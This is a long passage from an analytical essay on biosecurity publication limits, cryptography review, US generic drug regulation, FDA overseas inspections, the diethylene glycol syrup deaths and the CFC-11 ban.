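In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Both journals delayed publication, although the board could only advise them.

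In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, but the pause lasted about a year. Unlike the request to the journals, it limited the research as well as its publication.

The board reversed itself at the end of March. It had seen revised manuscripts and heard more about how the findings might help health officials to recognise dangerous strains. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June, so the board's request had delayed publication of the details by about half a year.

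The Dutch government told Fouchier that European rules on dual-use goods required him to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to an American journal. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

The licence requirement applied in Rotterdam but not in Wisconsin. Two teams had also reached similar results by different methods, which suggests that other well-equipped flu laboratories could have done the same. The remaining limit was mainly a condition on funding. On 29 March 2012, as the board began its second review, the US government introduced a policy requiring its agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins.

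### Policy since 2024

In May 2024 the US government issued a policy that extended these checks to more pathogens and asked institutions to identify risky projects before work began. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Institutions that violate the order can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

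The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the deadline for a new policy passed in September 2025 without one. The order also asked for a plan to govern research that receives no federal money. Funding conditions don't bind privately financed laboratories, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to regulate them.

Some scientists have begun to limit data as well as papers. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes and released in 2025, left out viruses that infect animals and plants so that the model would be worse at designing them. But Evo 2 has open weights and many of the missing genomes are public, so a user with enough expertise can train the model on them. Biosecurity researchers have since proposed restricting access to a narrow range of new data, chiefly measurements of how genetic changes affect a virus's ability to spread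 or evade immunity, while leaving most biological data open. Restricting access is more promising for unpublished results, because others would have to repeat the laboratory work to get them.

### Secrets and habits of review

The persistence view fits review practices better than it fits secrecy. The NSA's voluntary review lasted at least a decade, far longer than the six months for which *The Progressive* was barred from publishing its article. The review continued after the dispute that led to it had ended, and many researchers took part though the law did not require it.

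Even if the review was still running in 1996, it may not have prevented much harm, because foreign companies already sold strong encryption. By then its main value to the NSA may have been early knowledge of what academics were doing. Landau makes a similar point about the 1980s, noting that the NSA could more easily follow competing researchers when they sent it their papers.

Reviewers also have to recognise dangerous results. The NSA approved the grant that Rivest later used in developing RSA, one of the most important encryption methods ever published. According to an internal history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published an essential step towards making plutonium, a bomb material, because they had not connected their work with fission.

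It is also hard to tell whether researchers held back because of a norm or because of outside pressure. Cryptographers knew that the NSA might seek a law, and some wanted government grants. The American physicists of 1940 expected war. Earlier American experiments in voluntary censorship, which Pierce describes, had mixed results. A First World War scheme for the press largely failed because newspapers outside it printed the information. In the Second World War, officials issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good. Voluntary restraint seems to work best when people share a clear purpose and know exactly what to leave out.

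Cryptography was unusually well suited to prepublication review. Wallerstein noted that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and that a government agency understood the mathematics. He expected review to be much harder in other fields. Biology has far more laboratories, and a health agency often can't tell in advance which result will help an attacker.

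### What withholding can cost

Secrecy can keep a discovery from the people who would use it for defence. George Davida, a computer scientist who received a patent secrecy order in 1978, was the only member of the 1981 committee to vote against its proposal. He thought weak private encryption endangered the country more than open research did. Inman later moved towards this view. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that, if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could protect private companies.

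The harm from withholding research depends on how much the reviewers withhold and for how long. Inman also recalled that hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption in the early years, so withholding a few papers then probably left few users exposed. For flu research, the obvious remedy was to share the details privately with health officials and vaccine researchers, but in 2012 nobody had a workable system for doing so. Building one before the next dispute would make a temporary delay much less harmful.

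Trying to suppress research can also draw attention to it. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* publicized Morland's article, and Gilmore distributed Merkle's paper because the NSA had reportedly objected to it. Even a private warning reveals which research is sensitive. When the Stanford professor Martin Hellman asked the NSA which areas of cryptography he should avoid, its staff refused to tell him. Routine review reduces this problem, since an author who submits every paper learns little from having to submit a particular one. But a request to delete a paragraph still shows the author that the paragraph is sensitive.

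Finally, other people can nearly always rediscover what scientists withhold, but doing so takes time and can go wrong. By the spring of 1939, physicists had published several of the discoveries that Weart lists as having made the atomic bomb possible, including that fission releases neutrons. Followers still had to find the later steps themselves. The German scientists knew enough to test carbon, but one wrong measurement turned them away from it.

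## Generic drugs and the evidence inherited from the original maker

The leading producer in this case is the company that first brings a drug to market. The followers are the makers of generics, the copies that other firms may sell once patents and other legal protections no longer block them. US law lets a generic maker rely on trials that the original company ran and paid for, and in return requires it to repeat that company's warnings.

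### Two routes to approval

A company has to convince the FDA that a new drug is safe and that it works. It normally tests the drug on animals, then on a few people to find a tolerable dose, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom receive a placebo or an older treatment. It sends the FDA the results and a proposed label, which includes the long document that tells doctors who should take the drug, how much to give and what can go wrong.

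The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created a shorter route to approval for copies of existing drugs. Before then, a firm that wanted to copy a recent drug often had to run its own trials, which could mean giving sick people a placebo to answer a question the original maker had already answered. Under the Act, a generic maker files an abbreviated new drug application, or ANDA, which relies on the FDA's earlier finding about the original. The FDA's *Revising ANDA Labeling Following Revision of the RLD Labeling* (2024) lists what the applicant must show. The copy must have the same active ingredient, strength, form and label as the original, apart from a few permitted differences, such as leaving out a use that a patent still protects. It must also be bioequivalent, which means that about the same amount of the ingredient reaches the blood at about the same rate.

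The reasoning behind this, as explained in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), is that if an ingredient is safe and effective once it reaches the bloodstream, any product that gets it there in the same way should have the same effect. The paper calls this an assumption, but it is a sensible one for most tablets.

The lag between leader and follower is partly deliberate for generic drugs. A generic maker that wants to sell before a patent expires must tell the patent's owner that the patent is invalid or that the copy doesn't infringe it. If the owner sues within 45 days, the FDA generally has to wait 30 months before approving the copy, according to the FDA's *Certain Postapproval Requirements and Resources for ANDAs* (2026). The first company to file such a challenge can win 180 days of protection from certain other generic makers. These rules give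 the original maker some time to recover the cost of its trials and give followers a reason to attack weak patents. Davit and colleagues report that by 2008 generics made up 69% of US prescriptions but only 16% of prescription spending.

### The bioequivalence test

In a typical study, healthy adults take the generic on one occasion and the original on another, in random order, with a long enough gap for the first dose to leave the body. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples from each person after each dose. Most studies enrol 24 to 36 people. The samples give two measures of exposure, the drug's highest concentration and the total exposure over time (the area under the concentration curve).

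Statisticians then estimate the ratio of the generic's exposure to the original's. They work with logarithms, because blood concentrations tend to vary in proportion to their size. Let $\bar{d}$ be the average difference between the logarithms for the generic and the original, $SE$ the standard error of that average, and $t$ a multiplier that depends on the number of volunteers. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio is

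$$\left[\,e^{\bar{d} - t \times SE},\; e^{\bar{d} + t \times SE}\,\right]$$

The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25, for both peak and total exposure. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true ratio in 90% of studies. The lower limit reflects a judgement by FDA medical experts that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration is not clinically significant. The upper limit is 1.25 rather than 1.20 because the FDA also requires the original to deliver at least 80% as much as the generic, and 1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25.

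Suppose one generic's interval runs from 0.88 to 1.03. It passes because both ends are inside the limits. A second generic's interval runs from 0.78 to 0.99. It fails because 0.78 is below the lower limit of 0.80, even though the best single estimate of its ratio, the geometric midpoint, is about 0.88. The second product therefore probably delivers about 12% less than the original, which is within the test's 20% margin.

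The second company has failed to show that its copy is good enough, though the copy may still be good. If it repeated the study with two-thirds more volunteers and got the same average, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.80 to 0.96 and the product would just pass. The follower therefore has the burden of proof, and a small or careless study makes it harder to meet.

In the early years of its generics programme, the FDA asked whether a study had found a statistically significant difference between the generic and the original. Noisy data seldom show one, so a poor copy could pass if its results were erratic. A nearly perfect copy could fail if its study was precise enough to detect a trivial difference.

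People often misread the limits as allowing a generic to contain anything from 80% to 125% of the stated dose. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends that the drug content of the generic and original batches compared in a study differ by no more than 5%. Approved generics have also come much closer to the originals than the limits require. Davit and colleagues collected 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007, and found that the average difference from the original was 4.35% for peak exposure and 3.56% for total exposure.

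Those averages leave out every failed study, which companies didn't have to show the FDA until July 2009. The figures are therefore a good guide to the generics that patients receive, but not to how often firms copy a drug successfully on the first attempt. The researchers also worked for the FDA and were defending its method.

For a few drugs, a small difference in concentration can be dangerous, and some doctors have never trusted the ordinary test for generic versions of them. The American Academy of Neurology opposed switching epilepsy patients to generics without their doctor's approval, after reports of seizures in patients who had switched. For such drugs, the FDA now recommends a stricter study in which each volunteer takes both products twice. The repeated doses show how much each person's response to the same product varies, as well as whether the two products' averages match.

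### What the follower inherits

A generic maker inherits both the evidence that the original drug works and the warnings on its label. Every company wants the evidence, because it saves the cost of the trials. The warnings are less welcome, since a firm might sell more with a gentler label. The law doesn't let a company use the trial results and drop the warnings. The FDA can refuse an application if the label doesn't match the original's, and can withdraw its approval later if the labels no longer match.

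A generic maker could hardly have discovered most of the risks described in these warnings on its own. Suppose one in 300 patients who take a drug for a year develops liver damage. A year-long trial of 3,000 patients should find about ten cases. A bioequivalence study of 30 people would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one case if the volunteers took the drug for a year, and most volunteers take only one dose of each product. Without the original maker's trials, the generic would be sold with the same risk of liver damage but no warning about it.

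The bioequivalence test checks whether a generic matches the original drug, whereas in the laser example nobody had checked that the imported beam matched the original. This makes generics an unusually favourable case for the persistence view. A regulator who wants followers to inherit a leader's findings needs a similar way to measure whether the products are alike enough for the findings to apply to both.

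### Safety programmes for dangerous drugs

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, for drugs that are too dangerous to sell with a warning alone. A REMS may require doctors to take special training or pharmacists to see a test result before they hand over the drug. If the original has a REMS, the generic must have one too. The generic maker can join a shared system with the original maker or, in most cases, set up a separate one of a comparable standard. A generic's REMS doesn't need a plan for informing doctors or a fixed timetable for assessing its results, even if the original's does.

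Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Roche, the original maker, began selling it in the United States as Accutane in 1982, and generics arrived twenty years later. Since 2006 all the makers have used a single programme, iPLEDGE, which requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. Roche stopped selling Accutane in the United States in 2009, but the generic makers continued the programme.

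Thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, came to the US market only in 1998, as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. Its maker, Celgene, had to closely control who prescribed, dispensed and took it. A company that wants to sell a generic version has to accept comparable controls.

Those controls also gave Celgene a way to obstruct competitors. A generic maker needs a supply of the original drug for its bioequivalence study and would usually buy it from a wholesaler, which a restricted programme prevents. The generic company Mylan sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that it had used safety as a pretext for refusing to sell samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug. Celgene denied acting unlawfully and said it had legitimate safety concerns. The companies settled in 2019, before any court made a final ruling on the dispute.

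Original makers could also cause delay by prolonging negotiations over a shared programme, since a firm about to lose its monopoly has little reason to agree quickly. In December 2019, Congress responded to both problems by letting generic developers sue for samples and making it easier for them to run separate programmes. The provision on samples appears in the U.S. Code as "Actions for delays of generic drugs and biosimilar biological products". Any safety rule on a leading producer carries a similar risk if followers need the leader's cooperation to comply, because the leader can use the rule to block them.

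### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine treats people with severe schizophrenia whom other medicines have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that may lead to fatal infections. Under its REMS, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and doctors had to report patients' blood counts.

In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to end key parts of the clozapine programme. Doctors and patient groups had said its administrative burdens sometimes interrupted treatment and put lives at risk (Psychiatric News, 2025). In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting people to take part, and on 13 June it formally removed the programme. It kept the prominent warnings on every version of clozapine, original and generic, and still advises doctors to test patients' blood.

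The risk remained. FDA (2025) explains that the agency reviewed about 20 years of data and found that the danger is greatest in the first months of treatment but never reaches zero. Since the drug's approval in 1989, however, more doctors had come to understand the risk, and medical training and guidelines had come to cover it. The agency therefore concluded that the label was enough.

This supports the persistence view if doctors keep testing now that no pharmacist has to check. It is too early to be sure they will, because the FDA's evidence comes largely from years when testing was a condition of treatment. It is also unclear how much doctors learned from the programme, since medical schools and professional bodies would probably have taught them about a potentially fatal side effect anyway. The decision shows that an inherited safeguard can become harmful. Generic makers had taken on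 the enrolment system along with the warning, and it harmed patients whose treatment it interrupted, whichever company's tablets they took.

### Who has to update the warning

Clinical trials can miss side effects that appear only after years of use or in one patient among many thousands, so somebody has to keep the label up to date. Two Supreme Court cases showed that US law gave this job mainly to the original maker.

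Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after clinic staff injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, using a risky method known as IV push. A Vermont jury awarded her damages because the label had not warned strongly enough. Wyeth argued that federal law overrode her claim because the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It reasoned that FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times.

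Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. According to Quimbee's *Pliva, Inc. v. Mensing*, the FDA approved the original drug, Reglan, in 1980, and generics followed five years later. The label's warnings about tardive dyskinesia grew stronger several times as evidence accumulated, but the strongest came only in 2009. Doctors had prescribed the drug to the two women in 2001 and 2002. Both received generics, and they sued the generic makers for failing to warn them.

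In 2011 the Court ruled against the women by five votes to four. They had argued that the companies could have strengthened the label on their own, as Wyeth could have, or written to doctors about the danger. The majority accepted the FDA's view that its rules allowed neither, because a generic's warnings had to match the original's. A company could not strengthen its label to comply with state law without breaking the federal rule, so federal law prevailed.

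Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the companies could have asked the FDA to change the label for everyone. Because they hadn't tried, she thought they had shown only that they might have been unable to satisfy both laws, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court holds federal law preempts in generic drug cases* (2011). The women could have sued if their pharmacists had given them Reglan. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, conceded that from the patients' point of view the difference from Levine's case "makes little sense", according to the ABA Journal's *Patients Injured by Generic Drugs Can’t Sue over Labels, Supreme Court Says*.

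Requiring generic makers to copy the original maker's warning label can also stop them from improving it. This matters little while the original maker sells most of the drug and watches for side effects. Once generics take over, the companies with the most customers can't strengthen the label on their own and generally can't be sued for leaving it weak. The original maker can strengthen the label and can be sued over it, but it may have few sales left and little reason to look for new side effects.

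The FDA tried to fix this in 2013 with a proposed rule that would have let generic makers strengthen their warnings before the agency ruled on the change. Generic companies objected that this would expose them to lawsuits and raise prices. Different versions of the same drug would also have carried different warnings for a time, which could have confused doctors. These were real drawbacks, but a few months of conflicting labels seems a smaller problem than years of identical, outdated ones. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

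### After the original maker leaves

Generic makers must still have written procedures for collecting reports of side effects, and must report to the FDA every quarter for three years after approval and annually after that. If new information makes a label false or misleading, they must take steps to change it. In practice, that mostly means proposing a change to the FDA or copying one the agency has approved for the original drug. The FDA therefore keeps receiving information about harm after the original maker's monopoly ends, but the original maker and the FDA decide whether to change the warning.

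When the original maker withdraws its drug's approval, generic makers have no current label to copy. Citeline's *US FDA's Label Updating Effort Needs Legislation To Impact Generics* identified this as a gap that Congress would have to fill, and Congress partly filled it in December 2020. The new procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, covers drugs whose patents have expired and whose makers withdrew them for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. The FDA may tell the generic makers what their labels should say. They have 30 days to agree or object, and after considering any objections the agency can order the change. A company that disobeys the order is illegally selling a misbranded drug.

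The FDA may not select a drug for this procedure solely because of new safety information. It needs another reason, such as an outdated format or an accepted use that the label omits, and may then consider safety as well. The restriction probably exists because the agency already has a separate power to order safety changes, which the 2020 law leaves intact. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's draft guidance on that power covers generics as well as originals.

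A regulator can take over the original maker's job of updating a drug's warnings, but only if it notices the danger. The FDA has to spot a pattern in reports from many companies, and perhaps none of them knows the drug as well as the firm that developed it.

Inheritance on this scale also depends on generic makers needing the FDA's approval to sell in the United States. They would gladly use the original maker's evidence without being required to, but they copy the warnings and safety programmes because they would otherwise lose a very large market. A website that ships unapproved pills to American customers can skip the bioequivalence study and the warnings, even if the pills contain the same ingredient and carry the same risks. Approval also doesn't guarantee the quality of every tablet from a lawful maker. The study compares one batch of the generic with the original, and the FDA has to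 inspect the factory to find out whether the company makes later batches with the same care.

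## Inspecting overseas drug factories

India supplies about 40% of the generic medicines sold in the United States, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. The FDA can't shut down a factory in Gujarat, but it can keep that factory's tablets out of American pharmacies. To sell in the United States, the factory must therefore meet the same manufacturing standards as one in Ohio, even though most of the inspectors are based far away.

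### From registration to recall

A factory must first register with the FDA and list every drug it makes for the American market. By the end of September 2025, 4,816 foreign and 8,895 domestic drug establishments had registered, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. Those totals include blood centres and suppliers of medical gases. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a narrower count of 4,743 plants that the FDA considered subject to inspection, 58% of them abroad.

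Before approving a drug, the FDA may inspect the plant to check that its records match the application. Once the drug is on sale, inspectors return from time to time to examine the plant's general systems and also follow up complaints and tips. Some over-the-counter medicines don't need approval, so a factory can start selling them before any inspection. Akin's *ConOps 2.0* (2026), a law firm's guide to the process, explains that investigators list any significant problems on a form at the end of their visit. The FDA then puts the inspection in one of three classes, the worst being "official action indicated".

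That classification often leads to a warning letter, in which the FDA describes the violations and tells the company to correct them. The FDA can also issue an import alert, which lets border officials detain a factory's products without testing each shipment. Sun Pharma's plant at Halol in Gujarat received the worst classification after an inspection in June 2025 and remained under an import alert that blocked most of its shipments to the United States, according to Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026).

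An import alert doesn't remove tablets already in American pharmacies, so those require a recall. The company normally carries it out, because the FDA has no general power to order recalls of medicines. Foreign companies usually cooperate because they want to keep selling to Americans, but not all of them cooperate. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that two Chinese makers of active ingredients refused to give the agency records it requested.

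### Heparin, Ranbaxy and valsartan

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. In January 2008 a children's hospital in St. Louis reported that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions to it. The American company Baxter had sold the drug, which contained an active ingredient from a plant in Changzhou, China. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that behaved enough like heparin to pass the standard tests. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though it could not show that heparin had caused each one.

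Reactions had begun to increase about two months before the hospital's report. By then, the Changzhou plant had been supplying the American market since 2004 without an FDA inspection, because the agency had confused it with another plant with a similar name. Afterwards, the official standard for heparin began to require tests that could detect the contaminant, and the FDA opened its first offices in China. The new tests applied to every company selling heparin in the United States, including those not involved in the contamination.

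Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, had problems with its data, including false dates reported for stability tests, which show how long a drug remains fit to use. Dinesh Thakur, the employee whom Counterview (2025) credits with exposing the company's poor practices, contacted the FDA in 2005. The FDA blocked imports from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants in 2008. In May 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in fines, forfeitures and civil settlements. By then, a court order also required outside experts to check its data.

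Thakur first contacted the agency eight years before the guilty plea, and some of the false reports were made after that. Invented data is particularly damaging to generic drug approval, because approval relies on tests that the companies run themselves.

Around 2012, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. The new process created small amounts of NDMA, a nitrosamine that probably causes cancer in humans. There was no sign of deliberate adulteration. The company identified the NDMA in June 2018, after a customer complained about an unexplained signal in its own tests. Recalls followed in many countries, and the FDA put the plant under an import alert that September.

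The impurity had therefore gone unnoticed for about six years. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them. The risk to each patient was small, but millions of people take these drugs. Regulators then published methods for detecting nitrosamines and told manufacturers to check other medicines. Several contained them, including the heartburn drug ranitidine. Other firms, including some original makers, thus had to act on what was learned from an accident at one follower.

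In all three cases, someone other than a visiting FDA inspector raised the alarm. Inspections may still prevent contamination by making factories that expect a visit more careful, but those successes go unreported. The market-access rule also let the FDA act once it knew about a problem. But even a good inspection could not easily have found NDMA when neither regulators nor the industry knew to look for it.

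### How often inspectors visit

The GAO's figures cover drug plants only and include all the main types of inspection.

| Location | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 90 | 487 |
| Other foreign countries | 505 | 319 | 1,684 |
| United States | 694 | 444 | 1,980 |

At the 2023 rate, and assuming no plant was inspected twice that year, the FDA would inspect an Indian plant about every three years, an American one every four and a half, and a Chinese one every five and a half. The FDA therefore doesn't neglect foreign plants as a group, but its coverage is weakest in China, and inspections everywhere remain well below pre-pandemic levels. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports 989 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2024, compared with more than 1,300 in 2019 on the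 same measure.

More recent official figures combine drugs with medical devices. In fiscal 2025 the FDA inspected 217 establishments in India, 218 in China and 2,740 in the United States. For drugs alone, Rediff counts 212 inspections in India with known outcomes in calendar 2025, down from 284 the year before. Eleven of them received the worst classification, compared with 20 in 2024.

Staff shortages limit what the agency can do. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 investigators into its main pool of about 230 positions but lost the same number, many of them worn down by travel and workload. In June 2024, seven of the nine drug investigator posts in its China office were empty, as were four of the seven in India.

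### Advance notice

American factories have almost always received surprise inspections, while foreign ones had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to GAO testimony reported by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, gives practical reasons for the notice, including visas, travel, site access and the need to have the right staff and records available. But 12 weeks is long enough to clean a production line or rewrite a logbook.

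The FDA began testing surprise inspections in India and China in March 2022. In May 2025 it announced that it would expand them to foreign factories generally, saying foreign firms had enjoyed a double standard. It added that its inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though the foreign firms had advance notice. This comparison covers food and other products as well as drugs, and the gap may partly reflect inspectors choosing riskier sites abroad.

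Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, report that the share of unannounced inspections by the FDA's India office rose from 47% in fiscal 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal 2026. In the China office it rose from 19% to 61%. The India office's share rose mostly because it made fewer announced visits. About 65 of its 139 inspections were unannounced in the first period, and about 66 of 76 in the second. The China office roughly doubled its unannounced inspections, from about 36 to 70.

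Early evidence suggests that giving plants advance notice hides problems. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) described an unpublished comparison of Indian plants that had received announced inspections before the trial and surprise ones during it. The odds of the worst classification were nearly 250% higher in the surprise inspections. If one in ten announced inspections had ended in that classification, for example, a little more than a quarter of the surprise inspections would have.

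Comparing each plant with itself rules out the explanation that the FDA surprised the worst factories. However, the two sets of visits took place at different times, many of them separated by the pandemic's long gap in inspections, and some plants may have deteriorated. The FDA had planned about 250 visits of each type during the trial, which would have allowed a fairer comparison. Now that it gives advance notice of so few inspections in India, it may struggle to complete that part of the experiment.

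### Are Indian generics less safe?

Ball also co-authored the best-known attempt to measure whether these differences affect patients, *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025). The FDA treats each drug's origin as confidential business information, so the researchers extracted factory identifiers from a public database of drug labels and linked them to the agency's database of adverse events. The sample contained 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. Equivalent drugs had the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body.

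Drugs made in India had 54% more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, than equivalents made in the United States. Older generics accounted for the difference. Ball thinks this is because their prices have fallen furthest, which gives their makers the strongest reason to save money by lowering quality, and because buyers can't see the difference.

The explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. A report of an adverse event does not prove that the drug caused it. Widely used drugs also generate more reports than rarely used ones, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for sales. Ball concedes that the data are imperfect but argues that the errors should fall randomly on Indian and American products. They might not if companies differ in how diligently they collect and forward complaints. A tablet pressed in New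 Jersey may also contain an ingredient from China or India, which would make the two groups less distinct than they appear. The result is an average over many companies, so it is weak evidence about any particular factory.

Other figures are more favourable to India. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents large drug companies, calculates that the share of FDA inspections in India ending in the worst classification fell from 12% to 8% between 2015 and 2025, while the worldwide share rose from 9% to 13% (Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers notch cleaner USFDA inspections as global outcomes worsen*). The Alliance has an interest in that conclusion, and inspections assess how a factory is run, not how patients fare. Still, both findings could be true if Indian plants started from a low standard and have been improving.

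Every drug in the study came from a factory legally bound by American standards. If the difference in safety is real, having the same legal standards for all producers has not made their drugs equally safe.

### The syrup deaths

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet, poisonous liquid, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

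Diethylene glycol was still killing children more than 80 years later. In the summer of 2022, doctors in The Gambia noticed an unusual number of small children with kidney failure, and about 70 died. The World Health Organization (WHO) had syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals tested abroad, because The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. The tests found diethylene glycol and the related poison ethylene glycol. Maiden denied responsibility, and the Indian government said its own samples were clean. In autumn 2025, more than 20 children died in India itself, most of them in Madhya Pradesh, after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. A government laboratory found that the syrup was about 48% diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the permitted limit of 0.1%.

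Indian standards already limited diethylene glycol, and a laboratory can test for it cheaply, so ignorance can't explain the contamination. But the poison resembles the harmless solvents that syrup makers normally use and costs less, so a supplier can profit by substituting it, and a manufacturer can save a little money by not testing. Parents can't taste the difference, so someone has to test the ingredients, and someone else has to make sure the testing is done.

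Most Indian drug factories are not subject to FDA inspection. India has more than 10,000 drug manufacturing sites, according to The Straits Times' *India takes action against 90% of inspected high-risk pharmaceutical facilities*, while the GAO counts 592 that the FDA considers subject to inspection, or roughly 6%. The threat of losing American sales does not deter companies that sell nothing in the United States.

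India's response to the deaths abroad had a similar gap. From June 2023 it required a government-approved laboratory to test cough syrup before export, but it did not require the same test certificate for syrup for Indian children. The country has since tightened its general rules. Its regulators have carried out more than 960 inspections since late 2022, and about 860 led to enforcement, including orders to stop production. The 90% rate doesn't describe the whole industry, because inspectors chose sites that looked risky, but it does suggest there were many problems to find.

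### Borrowed inspectors

Poorer countries can rely partly on inspections done by others. Under WHO prequalification, which began in 2001, the organisation's experts examine the evidence for a medicine and inspect the factories that make it. United Nations agencies and large health funds use the resulting list when they buy drugs, so a manufacturer that wants their orders has to meet the standard. These donor-funded orders give manufacturers much the same incentive as access to American customers does. But the programme concentrates on priorities such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and doesn't cover an ordinary cough syrup bought by a private importer.

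Regulators in richer countries also share their work. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) explains that inspection reports from European, Swiss and British authorities can satisfy the American inspection requirement. The FDA accepted 392 routine inspections this way in fiscal 2025, of which 368 took place in the European Union, 24 in Britain and none in India or China. Sharing therefore helps mainly by freeing American inspectors to travel elsewhere. Broader cooperation has progressed slowly. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* says that a group of regulators now readily exchange plans for inspecting ingredient makers but share the reports less often, and that their joint inspections have fallen by half.

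Sharing more inspection reports would help a country like The Gambia when it buys from a factory that also supplies America or Europe. It would help much less when the factory sells only to countries that don't inspect, because there may be no report to share. The American rule changed how heparin makers in China tested their product because they wanted American customers and the FDA could check their work. A syrup maker that doesn't want American customers and can't be checked by the FDA can ignore a decades-old standard. Violations are also harder to detect than with an illegal gas, which monitoring stations can pick up from far away, because somebody has to test the syrup to find the poison.

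## The ban on CFC-11 and the discovery of illegal production in China

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 52 years and winds spread it worldwide, so instruments in Hawaii or at the South Pole can measure it without anyone's permission. In 2018, eight years after a worldwide ban took full effect, such measurements showed that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

Manufacturers used CFC-11 in aerosol cans, in cooling equipment and as a blowing agent, the gas that forms bubbles in insulating foam. When CFC-11 reaches the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks it apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from that light.

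### From a few producers to every country

Two chemists published a warning about CFCs in 1974, and the United States and several European countries then banned CFC-11 as an aerosol propellant. World emissions of the gas fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year to below 300,000 by around 1980, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). By 1987 they were back at about 350,000, because manufacturers were using more of it in foam and refrigeration. The early bans presumably kept emissions from rising even higher, but they covered only a few countries and one use, which was not enough to prevent the increase.

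The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, and later amendments turned the freeze into a complete phase-out. Developed countries had to stop producing CFC-11 by 1 January 1996 and developing countries by 1 January 2010. Companies in the United States, western Europe and Japan made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, so the leading producers had to stop 14 years before most of the producers that might have followed them.

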